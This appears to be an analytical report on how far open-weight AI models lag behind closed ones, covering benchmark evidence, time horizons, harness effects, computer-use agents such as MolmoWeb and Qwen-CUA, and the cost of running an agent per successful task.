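CAISI repeated the exercise in July with GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used on its attack logs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It scored 75% on the public SWE-bench Verified, against 87% for Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on PortBench, where it scored 42% against 61%, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on that benchmark than even Opus 4.6.

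### Why the tests disagree

The simplest explanation is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a public test without training on its questions, by trying many versions and keeping those that score higher. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and says it may therefore underestimate the lag.

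Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's report left out the three tests in the table on which V4 Pro did badly. One of them, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public, so test secrecy alone can't explain the difference. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its tests before seeing any results.

Some of the gap between public and private tests may have causes other than developers' behaviour. Many public tests are old and nearly solved. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics competitions CAISI used, which leaves little room for other models to score higher. Private tests also tend to measure different things. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, reasoning tests had the longest lags, but all the reasoning tests were private, so the longer lags could be due to the subject, the secrecy or both.

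Other biases in that analysis make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use another host instead of the developer's own service, and that host may run the model badly, as Moonshot found when it checked hosts of Kimi K2. OpenAI had access to part of the private FrontierMath test, which could have raised closed models' scores. Benchmarks also usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a high score early by luck.

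Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results. CAISI ran both Chinese models on servers it controlled, and first reproduced some of the developers' own scores to rule out faults in its set-up. CAISI is a US government agency and may prefer to find American models ahead, but it discloses enough of its method for critics to challenge it.

For an agent that will do work unlike any public benchmark, a lag of six to eight months is a better guess than three or four. This estimate may not hold for the newest models, because both CAISI assessments predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

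### Terminal, coding, research and professional work

A general index mixes exam questions with tasks that require a model to act. On tests of agents, the newest open-weight models seem to perform almost as well as closed ones on some kinds of work and clearly worse on others.

| Work | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | Opus 5.5, 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra, 58.2% | Developer (Moonshot) |
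| Terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 | Mostly developers |
| Software engineering | FrontierSWE | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Fable 5, 86.6 | Mostly developers |
| Rewriting programs | PortBench | GLM-5.2, 42% | GPT-5.5, 78% | CAISI |
| Professional work | GDPval-AA v2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5, ahead by 92 Elo | Mostly developers |

The K3.1 Pro result comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The K3 results come from Mozilla, which labels its whole comparison "mostly vendor-run". Mozilla also lists wins for K3 in programming, spreadsheet work and web research. K3 went straight to first place on a leaderboard for building website interfaces, where developers vote without knowing which model produced which page. That ranking is harder for a company to manipulate than a score it measured itself.

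Differences of half a point on terminal tasks mean very little, because repeated runs of the same coding agent can differ by several points. Fable 5's lead of 92 Elo over K3 is more substantial, and under the usual formula it means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of comparisons. Agents that build up long histories face another difficulty. When asked to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

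Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these counts are weak evidence of how K3 would do on a random task, but they suggest that it trailed Fable 5 even on tests likely to favour it. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi adds that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on all of them, typically using far more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. He estimated that K3 lagged by at least four months, and more likely six.

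Moonshot also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61% on its internal test of long coding projects, up from 56% for K3. Moonshot gives no closed model's score for comparison, so these results don't measure how far Kimi models trail closed ones.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its Intelligence Index when the model appeared in October (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison compares this with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and notes that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the top. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index.

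In those six weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, and Artificial Analysis had replaced the ten tests in its index with nine, some of them harder versions of the old ones. The model itself had not become worse. Hard tests produce larger score differences among the strongest models, so part of the new gap probably existed in October but the old index didn't measure it.

All of these scores come from very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few builders have the hardware to run it. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A builder running an agent on one machine can expect a lag closer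 to a year than to 64 days.

### How long a task each kind of model can finish

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long skilled people take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. The horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grew by a factor of

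2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

At any given time, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. When the best closed model managed 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model would have managed tasks of about 7 hours.

This factor depends heavily on the lag. The table shows the factor for other estimates of the lag, with the doubling time kept at 5.5 months. This relies on the loose assumption that a lag on general tests also applies to task length.

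| Lag | Where it comes from | Closed horizon as a multiple of open | Open horizon when closed is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | Raschka, 3 December | 1.5 | 8.2 hours |
| 4.4 months | Mozilla, from METR data | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
| 8 months | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7 | 4.4 hours |
| 10 months | Upper estimate for private tests | 3.5 | 3.4 hours |

Epoch AI's index allows another rough check. When Epoch launched it, a 5-point gain went with about one doubling of the time horizon. On that basis, closed models' time horizon was about 3 times (2^(8/5)) as long as open-weight models' in early 2026, when the gap was 8 points, and about twice as long in September, when the gap was 5 points. Both ratios are above Mozilla's 1.74.

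Mozilla misreads what a horizon is when it concludes that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of all 12-hour tasks and some shorter ones. If failures occurred at a constant rate, that model would finish 79% of four-hour tasks and one with a 6.9-hour horizon would finish 67%, yet Mozilla treats the two as equal at that length.

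The trend for open-weight models is also uncertain. Mozilla estimates that their time horizon has been doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would overtake closed models in less than a year, but this is a weak forecast because METR has tested relatively few open-weight models and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

Some direct evidence suggests that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found a larger gap on a simulated attack with many linked steps than on narrow cyber tasks. Clark thinks open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. He co-founded Anthropic and has a stake in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the private tests.

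### How the harness and the time limit affect a comparison

These comparisons attribute the score to the model, although every agent also has a harness, a prompt and a time limit. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those matter. Its agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that uses images to estimate how far away galaxies are.

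The researchers varied five things:

- how much the agent knew about the specialist model, from nothing to a full recipe
- whether it reasoned in words, and whether it kept that reasoning for later steps
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer
- whether it had 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- which of three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 it used

This gave 432 combinations. They ran each one five times on four tasks, for 8,640 runs.

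Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeats of the same combination. On the three tasks where the specialist beat the general model, information had the largest effect. The average score differed between the best and worst levels of information by 1.5 to 1.9 times the normal variation between repeats, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times between model sizes.

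With longer time limits, agents built on all three Qwen models finished more runs, but scores improved only with the largest. With the two smaller models, the average score fell, perhaps because the agents spent the extra time on approaches that were not working.

Wiedmann and colleagues then repeated the whole grid with a closed model, Claude Sonnet 5, which they considered roughly comparable to the largest Qwen model (397 billion parameters). Time mattered more than information for Sonnet 5, so a benchmark with a five-minute limit would disadvantage it more than one with a twenty-minute limit. Sonnet 5 made less than half as many tool calls as the Qwen model and about a fifth as many errors, but its average score was lower.

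The study shows that a single score at a single time limit can mislead, and that a harness tuned for one model may suit another badly. Telling an agent to check its work made almost no difference, for instance, while giving it a tool that scored its answer raised results on every task for both open-weight models that had it. The study does not show that a good harness can make up for a lag of several months, because it mainly compared three sizes of one open-weight family, Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and it used only four tasks.

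CAISI deals with this by giving every model the same simple harness and a fixed token allowance. It says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of these choices. Details of the prompt can still favour one side, even with a shared harness. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended wording for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

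A closed model's score can also include answers from another model. Mozilla notes that the Intelligence Index scored Fable 5 and Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so some of Fable 5's answers may have come from the weaker model that responds when a filter blocks a request. A builder choosing between two models learns more from running both on the actual task, with the agent's harness and time limit, than from their rankings in any index.

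### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Each of these estimates measures the lag from the date when the public, or at least an outside tester, gets access to a closed model. Developers finish their models earlier, and Epoch notes that they sometimes hold back the most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working 60 days before its release, for example, K3.1 Pro would have been 124 days behind what Anthropic could do, instead of 64.

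CAISI's July assessment is a rare one that includes a model not released to the general public, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On software tests, Mythos Preview was only slightly better than the best public model, scoring 80% against 78% on PortBench and 90% against 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Its lead was much larger at writing exploits for software flaws. The estimates may therefore understate the lag much more for some kinds of work than for others.

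Developers of open-weight models also hold models back, if only briefly, as when K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after its launch. But the largest American laboratories have more computing power and more reasons for secrecy, so the lag is probably longer when unreleased models are counted. This matters most for predicting when a capability that now exists inside a laboratory will be available for download. Someone building an agent can't use an unreleased model, so the lag behind public models is the right measure when choosing one.

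## Open multimodal models that operate browsers and computers

General estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones combine tests of exam questions, programming and office work. A computer-use agent also has to interpret what is on a screen and click or type in response, which few of those tests measure. Several groups have trained open-weight models specifically for this. The best match closed models on OSWorld, the most widely used desktop test, but most fall well behind on newer, harder tests.

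### What the model has to learn

The most basic skill is grounding, which means turning a description such as "the button for Friday" into a point on the screen. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each kind of action moved a desktop task forward. For clicks, the rate was 92.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.0% with MiniMax M3, an open-weight model with 428 billion parameters. MiniMax M3 sometimes missed the "x" when trying to close a window.

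Smaller models can learn to click well. In the same study, 82.7% of clicks by Qwen 3.8 27B were useful. An 8-billion-parameter model that Gupta and colleagues trained only to locate on-screen elements scored 91.8% on the ScreenSpot v2 grounding test, compared with 87.6% for Claude 3.7 and 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

An agent also has to keep track of information that isn't on the current screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, includes an expense-claim task in which the agent must find an employee's details in an old report and notice an email that arrives halfway through. Even the strongest closed models often failed when a task depended on such hidden information. They handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the plan, forgetting constraints or guessing when they should have asked the user.

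Finally, an agent has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. M3 spent an average of 64 steps on each achievable subgoal that it failed to complete, compared with 12 for Opus 4.8. All the agents examined in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

### Screenshots or page code

An agent that reads a page's accessibility tree gets the text and numbered buttons directly, so it has much less to work out than an agent that sees only a screenshot. Gupta and colleagues compared their screenshot agent, MolmoWeb, with a Gemini 3 Flash agent that read accessibility trees. Gemini was 7 points ahead on WebVoyager and 14 ahead on WebTailBench. But Gemini is probably a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tree helped.

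For a closer comparison, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 desktop software tasks that an agent could do either through the screen or with typed commands and scripts. It completed 73.0% through the screen, in an average of 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% with commands, in an average of 141 seconds. The 6-point difference in completion could be chance, but the difference in speed is too large for that. Commands are therefore attractive where they work, but Wei and colleagues had to leave out 19 of their 33 applications because the tasks in them did not suit a command line.

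### Inside MolmoWeb

MolmoWeb, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a small, fully open web agent that works from screenshots and comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its vision encoder, SigLIP 2, turns the screenshot into numerical features, an adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model, Qwen3, writes a thought and an action.

| Training data | Amount | Share of the mix |
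|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by a single text-based agent | 70,000 trajectories | 35% |
| Tasks done by a planner, an operator and a verifier | 35,000 trajectories | 18% |
| Single skills done by a text-based agent | 5,500 trajectories | 2% |
| Routes through websites' links | 16,000 trajectories | 2% |
| Tasks done by people | 36,000 trajectories | 18% |
| Single skills cut from the human trajectories | 116,000 trajectories | 5% |
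| Locating elements on a screen | 8.3 million examples | 15% |
| Questions about screenshots | 2.2 million examples | 5% |

Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the machine-made trajectories by working from each page's accessibility tree, without seeing screenshots. The harness saved a screenshot at every step, and software converted actions such as "click item 32" into the item's position in the image. An AI judge removed the failed runs, and the remaining runs became training data for a model that sees only screenshots.

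The planner (Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose the next subgoal, the operator (the tree-reading agent) carried it out, and the verifier (GPT-4o) checked the last five screenshots. Dividing the work this way raised the success rate on WebVoyager from 74.4% to 78.5%. For the link routes, a program clicked through chains of links on 500 popular sites, and a language model then wrote an instruction to match each route.

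Ai2 trained MolmoWeb on all of this data together by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded answers and actions. The training used 64 H100 GPUs and no reinforcement learning.

#### What still comes from other developers

MolmoWeb learned from closed models, although, as Gupta and colleagues stress, they did not distil it from proprietary agents that use vision. More than half of its training mix consists of trajectories by agents built on Gemini, which the researchers call the teacher. GPT-5 also wrote 3.8 million of the descriptions used to teach it grounding.

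Training on synthetic trajectories worked better than training on human demonstrations. An earlier version trained on 28,000 human trajectories scored 27.8% on WebVoyager, while one trained on 106,000 synthetic trajectories scored 67.8%. Even with 2,700 trajectories of each kind for the same tasks, the model scored 53.0% with synthetic data and 35.4% with human data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people wander more on unfamiliar sites, which makes their trajectories harder to imitate.

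MolmoWeb is built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language model and Google's SigLIP 2 vision encoder. Alibaba released Qwen3's weights but not its training data, so MolmoWeb is fully open only in what Ai2 added. A researcher can search the data Ai2 added for the source of odd clicking behavior, but can't search the text Qwen3 was trained on.

The download date also matters. According to the *MolmoWeb-8B* download page, Ai2 corrected this version of the model on 29 March 2026, five days after launch, so that its outputs would match those of the original.

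#### Results in one attempt

| Agent | Weights | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B | Open | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| Fara-7B | Open | 73.5% | 34.1% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o with labelled screenshots | Closed | 65.1% | 34.6% | 16.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 with labelled screenshots | Closed | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini computer-use preview | Closed | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

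MolmoWeb beats Fara-7B, which is about the same size, and GPT-4o, which is much larger but dates from 2024. It trails GPT-5 and Gemini by 7 to 22 points.

Sampling temperature also affects performance. An earlier version of MolmoWeb scored 68.5% on WebVoyager with some randomness, but 61.4% at a temperature of zero, which researchers often use to make runs more repeatable. Without randomness, it sometimes clicked the same spot repeatedly.

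MolmoWeb would also struggle to finish the train booking. It might find the cheapest fare, but Ai2 left logins and payments out of its training for safety and privacy reasons.

### What four attempts reveal

Gupta and colleagues also measured how often at least one of four attempts succeeds, a score called pass@4. They ran each task five times and averaged over every set of four runs. MolmoWeb-8B's pass@4 was 94.7% on WebVoyager and 60.5% on Online-Mind2Web.

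These are large gains over one attempt, but smaller than they would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case the scores would be:

WebVoyager: 1 − (1 − 0.782)^4 ≈ 99.8%

Online-Mind2Web: 1 − (1 − 0.353)^4 ≈ 82%

MolmoWeb fails all four attempts at a WebVoyager task about 5% of the time, over 20 times as often as it would if the attempts were independent. Its failures are correlated because some tasks are much harder for it than others, and an agent that misreads a menu once will probably misread it again.

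The Online-Mind2Web scores fit a simple statistical model in which MolmoWeb can never complete 37% of the tasks and completes each of the others 56% of the time. One attempt then succeeds on 0.63 × 0.56 ≈ 35% of tasks, and at least one of four succeeds on 0.63 × (1 − 0.44^4) ≈ 61%. The real tasks surely vary more than this, but the example shows why further attempts would soon stop helping, since in this model no number of attempts could raise the score above 63%.

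Pass@4 scores are a ceiling on what a user would get from four attempts, because they are calculated as if the user always knew which attempt worked. The same judge picks the best run and scores the test. When Wei and colleagues compared an AI judge with people on 120 desktop tasks, the two agreed on only 95. If a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each failed run, independently of the others, it will accept at least one of four failed runs 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4).

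Repeated attempts work better for searches than for purchases. An agent can search for the cheapest fare four times and compare the answers, but completing the booking four times would buy the user four tickets.

### Reinforcement learning and mixed actions

Supervised training shows a model what to do but does not directly penalise faults such as endless scrolling. Stronger systems add reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes such training in detail for a 27-billion-parameter agent that operates phones, browsers and desktops.

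The team first trained the agent on good examples, then corrected single actions. It collected cases of recurring errors, including choosing the wrong one of two similar icons, stopping before pressing "save" and repeating an action that had no effect. Each new action received a reward:

r = F × (w₁C + w₂CQ − λ₁S − λ₂L)

F is 1 if the action has a valid format and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the action is the right type, and Q measures how good its details are, such as how close a click is to its target. S penalises mistakes with sensitive actions, and L penalises repetition. The other symbols are weights chosen by the team.

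This can't teach an agent to avoid a sensible-looking click that causes trouble 40 steps later. The team therefore had the agent attempt whole tasks, several times each, while a program checked the final state and gave a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal for each run was its reward minus the average reward across that task's runs, divided by their standard deviation. If two of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

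The agent learns nothing from a task if all eight runs fail or all succeed. The team therefore used most of its computing power on tasks the agent completed only sometimes, and kept retesting the others in case they became useful. It had about 10,000 tasks with programs to check the results, and could run up to 10,000 simulated devices at once.

The agent can also mix screen actions with typed commands and issue several actions in one reply. In one task, it had to find a particular photo among many. It used a command to combine the photos into one image instead of opening each file, looked at that image, and went back to clicking. On OSWorld 2.0, 55% of its actions were commands, and it took 136 steps per task, compared with 327 for MiniMax M3, which took one action per step.

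#### Whether Qwen-UI-Agent is open

Kira (2026), in *Qwen-UI-Agent review*, checked on 24 August and found no endpoint for Qwen-UI-Agent and no weights on Hugging Face, although other Qwen models have open weights. Kira writes for eesel, which sells a different kind of agent, but the check was specific and listed what Kira did find.

Alibaba hasn't released Qwen-UI-Agent's weights, but its files mention an open licence, which suggests that it plans to. However, Tongyi-MAI Lab's *MAI-UI* says that only the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the same team's previous models are open, although the largest has 235 billion parameters. Until the weights are released, Qwen-UI-Agent is evidence of what the training method can do, but builders can't use it.

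Builders can download other models trained in this way. *UI Mate 9B* is a small one trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. XLANG Lab's *Qwen-CUA* describes the strongest, which the lab built with Alibaba's Qwen team. The model has 397 billion parameters, works only from screenshots and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### Five tests of desktop agents

Scores from different desktop tests are hard to compare because the tests differ in task length and success criteria.

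| Test | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 desktop tasks, most of them taking a person a few minutes | Programs check the final state |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 workflows, taking a person a median of 1.6 hours | About 27 checkpoints per task, mostly checked by programs |
| OSWorld-Pro | 305 tasks, each with about nine subgoals that depend on earlier ones | GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the whole trajectory |
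| MyPCBench | 184 errands on a computer filled with one fictional person's records | A Gemini model applies about six or seven criteria per task |
| OpenComputer | 1,000 tasks in 33 applications | Programs check about seven conditions per task |

Open-weight models have caught up with closed ones on OSWorld-Verified. Qwen-CUA scores 86.2%, compared with 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. eesel's *Qwen-UI-Agent alternatives* reports that Holo3-35B-A3B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 82.6% on the official leaderboard in August. A harness built around another company's model ranked first, at 90.2%.

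The next table shows how the same models scored on OSWorld-Verified and three of the newer tests. Scores are the percentage of tasks completed in full, and a dash means the test's developers did not publish a score for that model.

| Model | Weights | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld-Pro | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 83.4 | 20.6 | 77.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 78.7 | 13.0 | – | – |
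| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 75.0 | – | – | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 72.5 | 8.3 | – | 64.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 75.2 | 4.6 | 28.9 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 73.1 | 4.6 | – | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open | 56.2 | – | – | 32.3 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | Open | 52.3 | – | – | 5.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did about equally well on short tasks, but Sonnet was much better at long ones. They are the best pair to compare because their OSWorld-Verified scores are almost the same. Sonnet led by about 6 points on OpenComputer. On OSWorld 2.0 it completed only four more tasks, which is weak evidence, but its partial score, which counts checkpoints passed along the way, was 41.5% against Kimi's 22.1%.

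MiniMax M3 was 8 points behind Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified but 49 points behind on OSWorld-Pro. The best open-weight model on OSWorld-Pro, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, scored 55.1%. Other open-weight models, including Qwen-CUA and Holo3, have passed 80% on the older OSWorld-Verified but were not tested on OSWorld-Pro. M3 is therefore the better evidence that parity with closed models on the older test does not carry over to the newer one.

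#### Why the scores fall

One reason is that developers train on environments like OSWorld's. Alibaba, for instance, built its desktop training environment on OSWorld's virtual machine, which runs Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. OSWorld-Pro includes tasks on other versions of Linux and other desktop layouts, where buttons and menus are in unfamiliar places. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 67% of the tasks involving unusual applications but only 33% of those on unfamiliar systems. Opus 4.8's completion rate dropped less, from 79% to 68%.

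Model size also matters. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, which lost nearly all of its OSWorld score on OpenComputer, is far smaller than Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and kept about four-fifths of its score. The closed model Gemini 3 Flash also did poorly, completing only 16.4% of the OpenComputer tasks, though it had no desktop action format of its own in that test and had to use Qwen's.

Model size probably explains most of the gap between open-weight and closed models on MyPCBench. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on errands such as sending a friend money after checking a chat app for the right contact. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of them, and the best open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, completed 7.6%. But the Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that completed 19.0%, might be a fairer comparison.

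The harness may explain some surprising results. Kimi K3 scored only 39.3% on OSWorld-Pro, below a Qwen model less than a twentieth of its size, and fewer than half of its clicks helped. This might reflect a real weakness in K3, but Wang and colleagues used OSWorld's public harness, which may have worked badly with K3 because the model packed many actions into each step.

OSWorld-Pro also depends on a closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for its scores. The model agreed with human reviewers on 94.1% of subgoals, nearly as often as a second person did. But only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted hundreds of screenshots in one request, so once OpenAI retires them, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring exactly.

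#### The case that open models can keep up

Qwen-CUA is the main exception to the pattern. XLANG Lab reports that the model completed 18.5% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.3% for Opus 4.8 and 13.9% for GPT-5.5. On MyPCBench, it scored 58.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 62.0%. If these results hold elsewhere, an open-weight model can come close to a leading closed one even on long desktop tasks. Opus 4.8 had been available since at least June, and Qwen-CUA followed in August.

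Qwen-CUA's scores warrant caution because XLANG Lab helped to build both the model and the two OSWorld tests. It also trained the model on about 40,000 tasks, including long, personalised workflows like those in MyPCBench, and ran MyPCBench with a different set-up from the original. GPT-5.5 scored 47.3% on MyPCBench in XLANG Lab's comparison but 29.3% when Jang and colleagues tested it, so Qwen-CUA's 58.7% can't be compared directly with the 55.4% that Jang and colleagues reported for Opus 4.6. OpenComputer or OSWorld-Pro, which other groups built, would be a better check.

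The most recent of these results, from OSWorld-Pro, date from September 2026. They include Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 but not Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo, so it is still unclear how well the newest open-weight models operate a computer.

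## What it costs to run an open-weight agent, and what it still depends on

Downloading a model's weights is usually free, but running them takes processors, electricity and somebody's time. A builder can pay a host to handle all of that. By late 2026, some closed models cost no more than hosted open-weight ones. Which option is cheaper for a given agent depends on how many tokens it uses, how often it fails and, for a builder with its own machines, how much of the time those machines are in use.

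### One booking at three sets of prices

Providers charge different rates for new input, output and cached input, the part of a prompt that the service already processed on an earlier call. Most of an agent's input is cached.

Suppose the train-booking agent makes 40 calls with an average prompt of 20,000 tokens. That is 800,000 input tokens, of which perhaps 700,000 are cached, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of thoughts and actions. For the closed model GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI lists $2 per million new input tokens, $0.10 cached and $10 for output, so one attempt costs

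0.1 × $2 + 0.7 × $0.10 + 0.02 × $10 = $0.47

Without the discount for cached input, it would cost $1.80.

*Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), from the billing-software company Solvimon, lists prices for hosted open-weight models as of 25 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as Sol except for cached input, which is $0.20, so an attempt costs $0.54. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $0.66 for input, $0.022 for cached input and $1.98 for output, or $0.12 an attempt. The costs per attempt leave out the fees some providers charge for storing a prompt in the cache. They also assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true.

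### Memory and idle time

Builders who run a model on their own hardware first need enough memory to hold its weights. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it takes 17.5 GB and fits on a 24 GB graphics card with some room for the agent's history. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts the price of a secondhand card of that size at about $2,000 and its speed at 60 to 100 tokens per second.

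At 80 tokens per second, the card would generate the booking agent's 20,000 tokens in just over four minutes. If a whole attempt takes six minutes, the card could run 240 a day. Spread over two years, the card's price is $2.74 a day, and electricity adds about a cent per attempt (half a kilowatt at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour). An attempt costs 2 cents if the card is always busy and 28 cents if it runs only ten a day. At about 25 attempts a day, the card becomes cheaper per attempt than DeepSeek's endpoint.

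Self-hosting the largest models is much harder to justify. K3's weights take up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An H100 processor holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need 20 processors, and a builder would probably have to rent three servers with eight each. K3.1 Pro should need about as much, since Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as K3 with further training. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, the three servers cost $1,152 a day even when idle. The agent would have to make more than 2,100 attempts a day before this became cheaper than Moonshot's endpoint, even before counting the engineers' pay.

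### When the cheaper model costs more

The cost per successful task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs less per attempt therefore costs more per success if its success rate is lower by an even larger factor.

In July 2026, Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, and the model host Fireworks ran ten models six times each on 40 command-line tasks, using one simple harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $0.29 per attempt and GPT-5.5 cost $0.42. But Gemini passed only 23% of the time, against 67% for GPT-5.5, so each success cost $1.23 with Gemini and $0.64 with GPT-5.5. Most of Gemini's failures came from using up its token allowance.

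gpt-oss-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest cost per success, at 5 cents. Each attempt cost 2 cents, and 33% of attempts passed. However, it reliably solved only 8 of the 40 tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 25 and the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 26. Cost per success can therefore be misleading, because more attempts don't help with a task the model can't do.

Fireworks sells access to open-weight models, so it had an interest in the outcome. The published 6-point margin of error on each pass rate is too narrow to predict performance on other work, because the 240 runs of each model covered only 40 tasks. Costs vary with the workload and perhaps with the host. Arize paid $0.23 per attempt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $0.04 per task on its own tests in the same month.

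For a booking agent, failure costs more than tokens, because somebody has to notice the wrong ticket and cancel it. If c is the cost of an attempt, p the success rate and f the cost of dealing with each failure, the cost per success is

(c + (1 − p) × f) / p

The table applies this to the booking agent, with f set at $0.50, the pay for one minute's work at $30 an hour. The success rates are placeholders taken from Arize's results for GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b.

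| Arrangement | Model | Per attempt | Success rate | Per success, tokens or hardware only | Per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed endpoint | GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.47 | 67% | $0.70 | $0.95 |
| Hosted open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.54 | 66% | $0.82 | $1.08 |
| Hosted open weights | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.12 | 39% | $0.31 | $1.09 |
| Own card, 240 attempts a day | Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | $0.02 | 33% | $0.06 | $1.08 |
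| Own card, 10 attempts a day | Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | $0.28 | 33% | $0.86 | $1.88 |

When the cost of failures is included, DeepSeek is cheaper per success than Sol only if each failure costs less than $0.37, or about 44 seconds of that person's time. The Qwen row probably understates the cost per success, because the same model completed only 7.6% of errands on MyPCBench. At that rate, a success would cost more than $6 even on a card in constant use.

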